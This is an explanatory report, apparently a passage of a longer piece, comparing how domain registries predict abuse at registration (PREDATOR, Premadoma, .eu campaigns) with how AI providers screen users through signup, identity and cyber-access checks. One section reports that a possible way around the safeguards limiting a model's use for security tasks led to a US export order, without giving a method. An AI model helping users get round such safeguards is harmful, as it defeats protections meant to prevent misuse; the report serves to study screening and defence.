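# Predicting AI Misuse at Signup: Evidence from the Screening of Domain Registrations

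## What can be known about a user at signup?

A domain name is a readable internet address, such as example.com. People who send spam, spread malware or run phishing pages (copies of real sites that collect passwords) need many domain names. For more than a decade, researchers and the organisations that run the domain name system have tried to predict, when someone registers a name, whether that person will abuse it. Companies that sell access to frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, face a similar choice. They can try to identify likely misusers when people open accounts, or wait to see how people use them.

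Signup-time screening means judging the risk of a domain or account from the information available when it is created. Use-time monitoring means detecting abuse from what the domain or account does afterwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a typical case of use-time monitoring in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. OpenAI acted on what the accounts had done with ChatGPT, and their owners had used VPNs to mask their network addresses. Can an AI provider identify likely misusers like these at signup, well enough to act on the result? Domain registries have been trying to do this for longer than AI providers have.

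### How a domain name comes into being

In a domain registration, the registrant is the person or firm that wants the name, the registrar is the company that sells it, such as GoDaddy, and the registry operates the top-level domain, which is the last part of the name. Verisign runs .com and DENIC runs .de. According to the glossary of ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the system, the registrant asks a registrar for a name, and the registrar checks that it is free and passes the request to the registry, which adds the name to its master database. There are more than two thousand accredited registrars, according to ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023). Registrars may also sell through resellers, which ICANN does not accredit, but the registrar remains responsible for them.

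All this happens in close to real time, and staff rarely review the buyer. The DNS Abuse Institute's *Best Practice*, a guide for registrars on fraud checks, describes retail registration as a high-volume business with little human contact, in which a registrar with half a million names would process around 1,400 new registrations and renewals a day. So any screening has to be cheap and mostly automatic.

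Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *INFERMAL*, a study of what attracts phishers to particular registrars, that ICANN's contracts do not govern how country-code registries, such as those for .eu and .dk, handle abuse. Some of these registries verify identity, and some run machine-learning predictors on new registrations.

### How people reach a frontier model

The best-known way to use an AI model is through a consumer app, where someone signs up with an email address and types messages to the model. Developers use the API, which lets their software send requests to the model with a secret key that identifies the paying account. Organisations can buy a self-service team plan or negotiate an enterprise contract, and their staff then sign in through the employer.

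Some customers come through cloud platforms instead. Anthropic's *Enterprise deployment overview* for its coding agent lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft alongside Anthropic's own plans. A customer who comes through Google signs in with Google credentials and pays Google. Amazon offers two versions, and the difference matters for screening. On the Claude Platform on AWS, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, customers use Anthropic's own service, and Amazon handles sign-in and billing. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is also the data processor. InfoQ (2026) compares the arrangement to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which enterprise customers reach through cloud accounts they already have.

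Developers can know the least about users who come through resellers. *KBF* (2026) presents a method for testing whether relay and reseller APIs, which pass customers' requests on to a model, use the model the customer is paying for. The need for such a test suggests that these services are only loosely connected to the developer. The developer may see only the reseller's account and not know how many people are using it.

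So a model's developer can be in the same position as a domain registry, running the service that people want to misuse while another company holds the customer's records.

### What is in the file on the first day

ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026) requires a registrar for a generic domain such as .com to collect the registrant's name, street address, city, country, phone number and email address. The registry always receives the domain name and the registrar's identity, but it receives the registrant's contact details only if there is a legal basis and the two companies have a data agreement. The registry can therefore see patterns across every registrar that sells its names but may know little about each buyer, while each registrar knows only its own buyers.

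The registrar also sees the purchase. According to the DNS Abuse Institute, registrars can check for fraud using the payment type and country of origin, the buyer's network address and apparent location, the age of the account, and the number of earlier and declined transactions. Payment matters because people who register domains for phishing seldom pay under their own names. The Institute says they most often pay with stolen card numbers, so the name the registrar has on file may well be that of a victim.

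AI providers collect much the same information. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) covers name, contact information, date of birth and payment information. It also covers data the browser or device sends automatically, namely network address, device identifiers, browser settings, time zone and the time of each request. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* has a similar list, including a phone number at signup. Neither company asks everyone for proof of identity. The Next Web reported that Anthropic requires a government ID and a selfie from only some Claude users.

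Links to earlier accounts may be the most informative item. *Using Machine Learning to Identify Domain Abuse at Time of Registration* (Robberechts, 2022) assumes that malicious registrants reuse their details, and describes a predictor that flags any new registration containing a name, address, email or phone number from a list of previously reported ones. OpenAI has data it could use for something similar. It may keep the data of accounts it has banned, and it receives information from security and safety partners.

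A registrar can see the domain name a customer wants, and the name can be a clue to how it will be used. For example, a domain containing "login" and a misspelt bank name suggests phishing. A consumer AI provider has no equivalent clue when someone opens a chatbot account.

At signup, a domain has sent no mail and an AI account has submitted no prompts, so all the evidence is circumstantial. Some abuse therefore can't be predicted at that point, however good the predictor becomes. Criminals often break into websites that were registered honestly, and no check on the owner could have predicted the phishing pages that later appeared there. Nosyk and colleagues cite a survey of phishing that counted over 1.1 million domains added to blocklists in the year to April 2023, of which criminals had deliberately registered about 725,000. On those figures, screening at registration could not have caught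 roughly a third of the domains. Screening AI accounts has the same limit, because a thief can take over an honest user's account and an honest user can turn to misuse later.

### Why registries want to act early

The usual defence against bad domains is the blocklist, a shared list of names that mail and network operators refuse to deal with. Most blocklists add a domain only after someone has detected abuse. *Understanding the Domain Registration Behavior of Spammers*, a 2013 study of .com by Hao, Thomas and colleagues, measured how long domains appeared in spam. It used a spam trap, a mail server with no real users, so any message arriving there was spam. More than 60% of the .com domains in those messages appeared on only one day, and 5% appeared over a span of 60 days or longer. A blocklist that takes a day to react would miss most of the useful life of most of these domains.

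The 60% figure became a standard argument for early action, but it has since been slightly overstated. Desmet's slides on abuse of the .eu domain give it as the share of domains active for only one day after registration. Hao and colleagues counted only the days on which a domain appeared in one trap, and it could have been active elsewhere. They also point out that blocklists may partly explain the short lives, since a spammer has no reason to keep using a blocked name. Only 40% to 50% of the domains in spam or on one major blocklist were under 60 days old when they first appeared there. The older ones include some innocent names, such as google.com, that spammers merely mention.

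Still, abusers act as if a few days of use are worth having. One registrar told the DNS Abuse Institute that it let suspicious names go live while they awaited manual review. Abusive registrations rose at 6 p.m. on Fridays because the buyers knew they could use the names over the weekend.

Use-time monitoring is slower for some services than for others. A registry points a name at a server and never handles the spam or the phishing page, so it tends to learn of abuse from other people's reports. Misuse of an AI service happens on the provider's own machines, and OpenAI's policy provides for monitoring the content users submit. Waiting for signs of misuse before acting may therefore allow less harm at an AI provider than at a registry, provided the monitoring works and the provider can stop the harm in time.

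Another approach falls between these two. *Friend or Faux* (2020), a paper by Facebook researchers, describes fake accounts as passing through three stages, in which someone creates the account, connects with real people, and then begins the abuse. The researchers built a detector for the second stage because many fake accounts got through the first. According to the paper, fake accounts that passed the registration checks and made connections still made up roughly 5% of monthly active users in 2019.

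### Identity, genuineness and intent

Verifying a user's identity requires very different evidence from verifying their intent. Discussions of signup checks often fail to separate three questions: who the user is, whether the account is genuine, and whether its owner will do harm. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling access to the computing power that trains AI, describes "know your customer" checks, which banks use against money laundering, as a way to verify "the identity and intent of clients".

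Methods for verifying identity are the most settled. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, divide the work into steps: collect evidence such as an ID document and single out one real person, confirm that the evidence is authentic, and confirm that it belongs to the applicant. The guidelines don't cover whether that person is suitable for a service, so someone with a valid passport and bad intentions can pass every step.

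Checking whether an account is genuine means finding out whether it belongs to a person who means to use it as an ordinary user would or is one of thousands that a script created. This doesn't require knowing anyone's name. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao et al., 2019) describes a system at the Chinese network WeChat that links new accounts with synchronised or abnormal registration patterns and flags the dense clusters. It flagged about 400,000 of every million new accounts, and WeChat's security team found on manual checking that over 96% of the flags were right. The result is impressive, but it provides no information about a real person who opens one account.

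An AI provider would most like to know a new user's intent, but signup data contains no direct evidence of it, so screening has to rely on proxies. For domains, the main proxy has been bulk buying, because spammers need many names and most businesses need few. This proxy suits misuse that requires many accounts, where whether an account is genuine is a decent indicator of its owner's intent. It is much less useful against misuse that requires only one account.

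### How to score a prediction

Four measures describe how well a screening system performs. The base rate is the share of all signups that belong to future misusers. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of those signups that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate signups that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged signups that belong to future misusers.

Hao and colleagues counted 12,824,401 new .com names over five months of 2012 and traced 134,455 of them to spam, a base rate of about 1%. Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm* (2016) reports that PREDATOR, a registration-time predictor that Hao, Feamster and others built later, had 70% recall and a false positive rate of 0.35% in tests. Assuming the two sets of figures can be combined, they give the following results for 10,000 signups.

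| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future misusers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Legitimate users | 35 | 9,865 | 9,900 |
| Total | 105 | 9,895 | 10,000 |

Precision here is 70 out of 105, or about 67%. One flag in three is for an innocent customer, even though the system wrongly flags only one legitimate signup in 283. The likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate, measures the strength of a flag. Here, a flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 200, from 1 to 99 to about 2 to 1. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only one signup in 10,000 were a misuser, the same system would flag about 35 innocent people and at most one misuser per 10,000 signups.

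The base rate is less certain than it looks in the table because it depends on the ground truth, the labels against which researchers score a prediction. Hao and colleagues labeled a domain as a spammer's if it appeared in their spam trap or on either of two blocklists. If they had used only one of those blocklists, URIBL, the base rate would have been 0.4%. They left out a third blocklist, Spamhaus, after learning that its operators already used registration data to decide what to list, which would have made it partly circular to score a registration-time predictor against it. In all of these figures, spam domains that no list caught count as legitimate.

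The evidence on whether an AI provider could do as well is uneven. Tests like PREDATOR's show how well a predictor works on past registrations. According to the DNS Abuse Institute (2023), several registries, including those of .nl, .eu and .uk, were running predictors in production in 2023. Their results can show how well a predictor works once attackers have a reason to adapt. Comparisons across registrars, such as that of Nosyk and colleagues, provide evidence on whether stricter checks are associated with less abuse. For AI accounts, privacy policies show what data providers collect and ban announcements show whom they caught, but not how many misusers went unnoticed.

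## What do AI providers check at signup today?

OpenAI and Anthropic ask for little when someone opens an account. They document many checks on their users, but most of these fall later, when a user asks for a stronger capability or when the company has already noticed something about the account. An extra check that only some users face, because of their apparent risk or because of what they have asked for, is a step-up check. These were the main documented checks in late 2026:

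| Check | Company | When it falls | What the user provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age declaration | Both | Signup | A statement of age |
| Phone check | OpenAI | First API key | A phone number |
| Organisation verification | OpenAI, announced April 2025 | Request for certain models or features | Government ID, business records or both |
| Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak | OpenAI, since February 2026 | Request for fewer limits on security work | Government ID, a hardware key and a professional reason |
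| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, in three tiers since October 2026 | Request for fewer limits on security work | ID or business records, and a description of the work |
| Age prediction | OpenAI, since January 2026 | After a flag | A selfie or government ID |
| Age assurance | Anthropic | After a flag | A selfie, an ID or a digital proof of age |
| Identity verification | Anthropic, 2026 | After a flag, before some capabilities, or in routine checks | Government ID and sometimes a selfie |

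### When someone opens an account

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask new users about their age and take the answer on trust, so someone who lies will pass either check. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reports that people who give an age under 18 at signup automatically get extra safeguards. Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use its consumer product, and according to its *Age assurance on Claude*, new users must confirm that they are 18 or over when they set up an account.

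OpenAI also checks a phone number, but only when an account creates its first API key. OpenAI says the same number works for three accounts. The check mainly makes bulk misuse harder, since someone who wants 300 API accounts needs 100 phone numbers. A person can still open a single account with the number they already have.

A phone number can also link a new account to an old one. OpenAI promises to remove a deleted ChatGPT account's number from its system after 30days, but this doesn't cover accounts it disabled for breaking its rules. It may therefore be able to recognise a banned user who signs up again with the same number.

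Anthropic also considers where people sign up. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed "account creation from an unsupported location" as one of four reasons it might ban an account after an identity check. This is a rule about who may use the service. Applying it doesn't require predicting what the user will do, so it treats an honest researcher and a criminal in the same country the same way.

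Most businesses that take card payments run fraud checks, so either company may run some at signup that it doesn't describe. But none of the documented signup checks estimates how likely a new user is to cause harm.

### Before a stronger capability

In April 2025, *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reported that OpenAI would require organisations to verify themselves before using certain future models through its API. They would need a government ID from a country the API supports, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Like the limit on phone numbers, this didn't affect someone with one organisation, but it slowed down anyone who needed a series of them, for example because OpenAI kept banning the ones they had. One passport could still verify about four organisations a year.

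The limit has since become stricter. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person could verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI might block access after repeated attempts. The applicant needs the original physical document, because OpenAI rejects photocopies, scans and digital IDs. For some products, OpenAI also asks for business records, such as a legal name, an address and a tax or registration number, along with accurate information about the organisation's activities or its intended use of OpenAI. It may compare these with official records and carry out "compliance or risk screening", which it doesn't explain. An organisation that fails verification keeps its existing access.

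A verified organisation can still have many unverified users. Litan, an analyst interviewed by IT Brew (2025), pointed out that OpenAI was verifying organisations, not individual users. She also noted that Microsoft's Entra sign-in connects to the identity systems that large employers already run, and IT Brew mentioned Google's administrator controls for its Gemini app. Such controls let a customer decide which of its staff can use a model, but they don't help the provider decide whether to trust the customer.

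Both companies have stricter checks for computer security work, where a defender and an attacker may make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code, either to fix them or to exploit them. Blocking all such requests hinders honest security work, so OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 to relax its restrictions for people it had more reason to trust. Its strongest model for security work at the time was GPT-5.3-Codex.

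To join OpenAI's trusted cyber access programme, now called Daybreak, an individual has to pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also asks applicants about their professional use of the models. It doesn't expect this screening to prevent every misuse, according to its *Request Daybreak Access*, and it keeps other safeguards. The model may still refuse an approved user's request, or an automatic filter may block it.

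In summer 2026 OpenAI added a rule that individual members must have a hardware security key, a physical device that holds a sign-in secret nobody can copy to another machine. OpenAI later moved the deadline from 1 September to 1 October. An ID check establishes who applied for access, and the key makes it more likely that the same person is still using the account months later, because a thief who has only the password can't get into the approved account. A member whose account no longer meets the security requirements can lose access and must then verify their identity again.

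OpenAI has found a technical fault in its verification process at least once. It removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again. OpenAI calls this "our error" on its help page but doesn't explain the fault or say how many accounts were affected.

Anthropic's equivalent is more elaborate. Since 6 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, it has offered three tiers:

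- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply with an ID and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to decide in two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target for a decision is two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower.
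- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems, such as power grids and the networks that carry transfers between banks. Organisations can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

Applicants for Red Team Access need a track record. An established testing firm can point to a recent public credit for finding a software flaw, or to a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without either must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with relevant certificates, and a recent report, work order or client reference. This is better evidence of intent than a passport, because a criminal would find it hard to produce a year of genuine security work on the day of applying. The evidence is still indirect, since a reputable firm can employ a dishonest tester. Anthropic generally requires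 members to let it keep their data so it can watch for misuse.

The programme also lets Anthropic learn about customers who buy Claude from another company. A customer who uses Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud has to create an Anthropic account and link the cloud account to it before applying. But Anthropic gets this information only about customers who ask for the extra capability.

### After a flag

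OpenAI's age prediction is the documented check that most resembles the predictors domain registries use. A model estimates from account data whether the user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account that the model flags stays active but moves to a version of ChatGPT with protections for teenagers. OpenAI asks for proof of age only from flagged users who want the restrictions lifted. Adults can provide it with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country.

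Most of the signals come from how the account is used. OpenAI lists how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age, and it may also consider the general topics the user talks about. On the first day, almost none of these signals except the stated age is informative, so the same system could do little at signup.

Age is also easier to screen for than misuse, because people can correct a mistake about their age with a document. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager can show a driving licence, but no document can prove the good intentions of someone whom a provider mistakes for a future criminal.

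Anthropic treats suspected minors more severely than OpenAI does. It disables the account and reinstates it only if the user passes an age check by Yoti, an outside company. An adult mistakenly flagged on Claude loses access to the whole account until the check is complete, while an adult mistakenly flagged on ChatGPT loses some features.

Anthropic checks identity for wider purposes, including preventing abuse and enforcing its rules. Under a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, it may ask users to confirm their age or identity. This can involve a government ID, a selfie and a set of facial measurements (a "facial geometry template") for comparing the selfie with the ID photo. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the change applies only to consumer accounts, not to business plans or the developer platform.

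The Next Web reported that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the ID requirement concerned only a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged for possible violations but not banned. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) described it as part of an appeals process. On this description, the check gives suspected users a way to keep their accounts, and ordinary new users would never see it.

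The November 2026 version of Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, lists broader grounds for a check than the spokesperson described. Users might have to verify themselves when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. A routine check could apply to someone who hasn't been flagged. Both descriptions can be true, because the spokesperson was explaining one policy change and the help page covers every identity check, including those for the cyber programme. The page doesn't give the share of users who face a check or how often each trigger applies.

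OpenAI also occasionally asks consumers for ID outside its special programmes. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, it does this to make sure users are eligible for its services, and it makes no exceptions for people who object.

Some users say they lost their accounts after completing identity checks. *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (Tech Times UK, 2026) covered complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who said Anthropic had suspended their accounts after the checks. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that some Chinese passport holders said their accounts had closed after verification, while others said they could still use Claude. If those reports are accurate, Anthropic is probably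 not banning everyone who shows a Chinese passport.

### The US order on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government tried to make nationality the test. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models at the time. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the order was an "is-informed letter", which imposes an export licence requirement on a particular company. Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even its own foreign employees.

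Export controls usually apply to the transfer of sensitive technology. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), the department was applying them to the mere use of a model, which was unprecedented. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* discussed it, so early accounts relied on Anthropic's description.

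The order was meant to prevent misuse. According to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, Anthropic said the order concerned a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some security tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic described the problem as narrow. Excluding foreigners was a blunt response, because a method of bypassing the safeguards would presumably work just as well for an American.

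Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality to keep the two models available only to Americans. It had ID from only some users, and an ordinary US driving licence generally doesn't show whether the holder is a citizen. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

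The department authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown. It ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures. The restriction had lasted 18 days.

The Next Web found it difficult to separate the identity checks from Anthropic's dispute with Washington because the company's new privacy policy appeared in the same month. Anthropic said the checks were unrelated to the release of Fable and Mythos. The dates give this some support, since PPC Land reports that Anthropic published the privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the order. However, The Next Web dates the identity verification document to 17 June.

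According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and officials were to approve each customer's access. Such strict signup screening is practical only for a small number of customers, not for a consumer service with hundreds of millions of users.

### Owners and resellers

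In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced rules about the people and organisations behind their customers. Anthropic's rules took effect on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). A business can't use Claude if it is headquartered or legally registered in an unsupported region, or if people or organisations there control it or own a majority of it. Anthropic described this as a clarification of its existing policy.

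The rule is hard to enforce with ordinary signup data. A subsidiary in a supported country can have a local address, payment card and staff, none of which reveals who owns it. To find out, Anthropic would need ownership records or an honest answer from the customer. It now verifies some business customers by asking for a legal name, an address and a registration number, which give it a starting point for tracing ownership.

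Since 20 November, OpenAI has required third-party services that connect users directly to its models, such as model routers and AI gateways, to get its approval. They must meet its requirements on safeguards and investigate suspected violations. It makes sense to give resellers part of the work, because they can see who their customers are. How well this works will depend on how closely OpenAI checks the resellers. A service that resells access without permission also has a strong incentive not to apply.

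### What the companies publish about accuracy

OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages and announcements about these checks don't describe a predictor of misuse at signup, so they give no recall or precision for one. OpenAI acknowledges that its age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. The companies' verification pages don't give the share of applicants who pass, the share who fail by mistake, or the share of verified users who later break the rules.

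The companies may well have some of these figures. A provider has good reason to keep a predictor's signals and thresholds secret, since attackers could use them to avoid being flagged. Publishing recall and the false positive rate would reveal much less, and would let outsiders judge whether the checks are worth the trouble they cause honest users.

The closest published figures are counts of enforcement actions. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that total doesn't show how many were banned at signup.

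## How do registries predict abuse from registration data?

Registries predict abuse mainly by looking for signs that someone is buying domains in bulk. Nosyk and colleagues point out that abusers constantly need new names, because blocklists and registries cut off an abusive domain soon after they learn of it. Buying hundreds of names one at a time is slow, so abusers buy them in batches, often from the same few registrars and with the same contact details. This leaves patterns in the registration data before any of the names has done harm. Feamster, who helped build PREDATOR, described the idea to Princeton University as an intuition that malicious users behave differently from legitimate ones, and there is good evidence for it, at least for spam.

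### Buying in batches

In their 2013 study of .com, Hao and colleagues grouped new names by registrar and five-minute interval. Half of the spammers' domains were registered in groups of ten or more, and over 10% in groups of more than 200. The researchers suggest that spammers buy in bulk for convenience, to get discounts, or to use stolen cards before the bank cancels them. One registrar, Moniker, let customers register up to 500 names at a time.

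Hao's doctoral thesis, *Early Detection of Spam-Related Activity* (2014), describes 126 .com names that the registrar Moniker registered within five minutes one afternoon in March 2012. Of these, 125 later appeared on a blocklist or in a spam trap. Many looked alike, such as askhomelender.com and askhomelenders.com. The names Hao shows took between 5 and 122 days to appear on a blocklist or in the trap, but anyone looking at the whole batch could have been suspicious on the first day.

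A large group of names can also mean that a registrar is busy. On Hao and colleagues' figures, GoDaddy registered about 90 new .com names every five minutes, mostly for customers who had nothing to do with each other. The researchers therefore needed a definition of "abnormally large" for each registrar. They used a compound Poisson model, in which customers arrive at random at some average rate and each buys a random number of names. If N customers arrive in an interval and customer i buys Xᵢ names, the total is Y = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N. The average and variance of Y are enough to estimate both rates:

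- average names per customer = variance of Y ÷ average of Y − 1
- average customers per interval = average of Y ÷ average names per customer

For example, suppose a small registrar sells an average of 6 names per interval, with a variance of 18. The model gives 18 ÷ 6 − 1 = 2 names per customer and 6 ÷ 2 = 3 customers per interval. The chance of selling 40 or more names in one interval is then less than 1 in 100,000. Hao and colleagues fitted the model separately for each registrar and each hour of the day. They left out the largest batches where this improved the fit, so that unusual purchases didn't distort the estimate of normal trade. They then called a batch a spike if its size had a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

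By this definition, 42% of spammers' domains were registered in spikes, compared with 15% of all domains. Being in a spike is therefore weak evidence, multiplying the odds that a domain is a spammer's by just under three. A domain's history also helps, because spammers like to re-register recently expired names. A name re-registered in a spike within three months of expiring had a 7.7% chance of being a spammer's, compared with about 1% for all new names. Even so, more than nine in ten names re-registered this way had no known link to spam. Hao and colleagues concluded that no single feature was a "smoking gun" and that a predictor would have to combine many.

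Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues at ICANN later studied 16.6 million names registered under generic top-level domains in the first three months of 2025. In *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, they argue that five-minute windows are too coarse because they group unrelated customers of a registrar together. They instead sort names by registrar and by name servers, the machines that hold a domain's technical records, and then look for dense clusters of creation times, in which each name follows another within five seconds.

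They also identified a high-confidence set of batches, each with between 10 and 1,000 names that resembled each other or shared an unusual style. When they checked a sample of results against one registrar's account records, every batch of ten or more names belonged to a single customer.

| Type of domain | In any batch | In a high-confidence batch |
|---|---|---|
| All new domains | 42.0% | 16.0% |
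| Spam | 65.1% | 45.7% |
| Phishing | 46.7% | 24.2% |
| Malware | 40.8% | 22.2% |
| Control of infected computers | 31.3% | 14.3% |

Spam domains were almost three times as likely as the average new domain to be in a high-confidence batch, which is close to Hao and colleagues' ratio for spikes in 2012. The two methods define a batch differently, so the match may be partly luck, but spammers evidently still buy in bulk. Phishing domains were only one and a half times as likely as average to be in a batch, and domains for controlling infected computers were slightly less likely than average, although the sample was small. Bulk buying therefore predicts abuse better when the abuse requires many domains.

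### Twenty campaigns in .eu

The .eu registry, EURid, holds registrants' contact details as well as registrars and creation times, so researchers could link purchases that the same person had made weeks apart. They started from blocklisted names and looked for days with many bad registrations and for unusual combinations of details, such as a country and an email provider. They grouped names that shared details into campaigns. According to Desmet, the data covered 824,121 registrations between April 2015 and May 2016, of which 20,870 (2.5%) appeared on blocklists.

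Vissers and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Ecosystem of Malicious Domain Registrations in the .eu TLD*, found that 20 campaigns accounted for at least 80% of the malicious domains. Desmet and Van Wesemael (2019), in *Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in .eu*, conclude that at most 20 actors were behind those campaigns. There may have been fewer than 20 people or gangs, because a later analysis linked some of the campaigns to each other.

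In the simplest example, campaign c_14, someone registered domains under a single fake identity for 41 days, and 989 of them (95%) ended up on blocklists. Most blocklisted .eu domains were listed within five days of registration. A registry that compared new registrants with those of recently blocklisted domains could therefore probably have recognised this identity after about a week, more than a month before the campaign ended.

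Registrations in other campaigns were harder to connect. The people behind c_11 used four registrars over eight months and combined two email accounts, three phone numbers and four street addresses, but their registrations still overlapped because they kept reusing these details. Blocklists caught only 54% of the campaign's domains. Across all the campaigns, manual checks suggested that fewer than 1% of the domains missing from blocklists were innocent, so the shared details had exposed many additional bad domains.

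The campaigns varied in pace. One produced 154 malicious registrations in 306 days, and another 1,978 in 37 days. Some ran on a fully automatic schedule, while others followed office hours, paused for holidays and included registrations with typing mistakes. A predictor can also use these patterns, by comparing purchase times and recognising slightly different spellings of the same address.

### An invented purchase

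Following one purchase through three systems shows how registries combine such clues. Suppose that at 2:12 p.m. on a Tuesday, a fraudster buys 40 domains from the small registrar in the earlier example, which usually sells about six every five minutes. One of them is quickparcel-fee24, which imitates a fictional courier firm, Quickparcel. The fraudster registers it for one year under the name Anna Nowak. The address is a real street in Warsaw with a postcode from Kraków, and the email account is with a small free provider. The phone number was used to register several phishing domains last month.

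The three systems cover different top-level domains, so imagine the fraudster making the same purchase under .com, .eu and .pl.

### PREDATOR

*PREDATOR* (Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2016) introduced a predictor of the same name, and Hao's thesis describes its design in detail. Its input is a record of changes to .com, which Verisign updates every five minutes. PREDATOR uses no information about the buyer, such as Anna Nowak's name, address or phone number.

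From this record and the domain's history, it calculates 22 features. Thirteen describe the current registration:

- the registrar, the name servers, and the network addresses and networks of those servers
- the hour and day of the week, and the number of years the buyer has paid for
- six properties of the name, including its length, its three-character sequences, and whether it has digits or a hyphen

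The longest English word in quickparcel-fee24 is "parcel", which makes up 6 of the 17 characters. PREDATOR also measures how closely the name resembles known spam domains, using edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. Turning quickparcel-fee24 into quickparcel-pay24 takes three changes. Dividing 3 by the length of 17 gives a score of 0.18, and identical names would score 0.

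Four more features cover the domain's history, such as whether anyone has owned it before and how long ago it expired. Quickparcel-fee24 is brand new, so these add little. The last five features describe the batch, meaning all the names registered through the same registrar in the same five minutes. These are the most revealing in this case, because the batch is far larger than usual, nearly all its names are brand new, and most of them resemble each other.

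PREDATOR turns these features into numbers. The registrar, for example, becomes 906 yes/no columns, one for each registrar, and the three-character sequences become another 50,653. Each domain is then a list of about 100,000 numbers, most of them zero.

A classifier called a Convex Polytope Machine then scores the list. A simple linear classifier would give each feature a weight, multiply and add up, and flag the domain if the total is above a threshold. The Convex Polytope Machine has several sets of weights, calculates a total with each, and keeps the highest:

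f(x) = max(w₁·x, w₂·x, …, w_K·x)

Here x is the list of numbers for a domain and each w is one set of weights. A domain passes only if all its weighted totals are below the threshold. The domains that pass lie inside a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, and each set of weights provides one side.

Using several sets of weights helps because spammers don't all behave alike. Suppose one set gives 2 points for a spike and 1 for similar names in the batch, while another gives 1 point for a spike and 2 for a recently expired name. The system flags any name that scores above 2.5 on either set. Quickparcel-fee24 scores 3 on the first set and 1 on the second, so the system flags it. A recently expired name in a spike of dissimilar names scores 2 on the first set and 3 on the second, so the system flags it too. PREDATOR learns its weights from past domains with known outcomes. Hao also tried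 two more common kinds of classifier, a support vector machine and a random forest, but they either detected less abuse or took longer to train.

PREDATOR can't deliver every result at the moment of purchase, because it collects name servers for up to two hours after registration and has to wait for each five-minute batch to end. Both delays are short compared with the days or months a blocklist may take.

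### Premadoma

Spooren, Vissers and colleagues (2019) designed Premadoma for the .eu registry, which put it into daily use. The system builds on the campaign research and has access to the registrant's contact details. It combines three models: two that assess a registration by what it is associated with, and one that searches for similar registrations.

The two reputation models use the track records of what Desmet calls "facilitators": the registrar, the name servers, the email provider and the phone number. For each one, Premadoma calculates the percentage of its registrations that turned out to be malicious over the past 15, 30 and 60 days and over all time. Suppose that in the past 30 days, 6% of the small registrar's names were malicious, along with 40% of those using the free email provider and all of those with Anna Nowak's phone number. Both models use an algorithm called PART, with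 different settings, to learn if-then rules from such percentages. One rule might flag any registration whose phone number and email provider both have a bad recent record.

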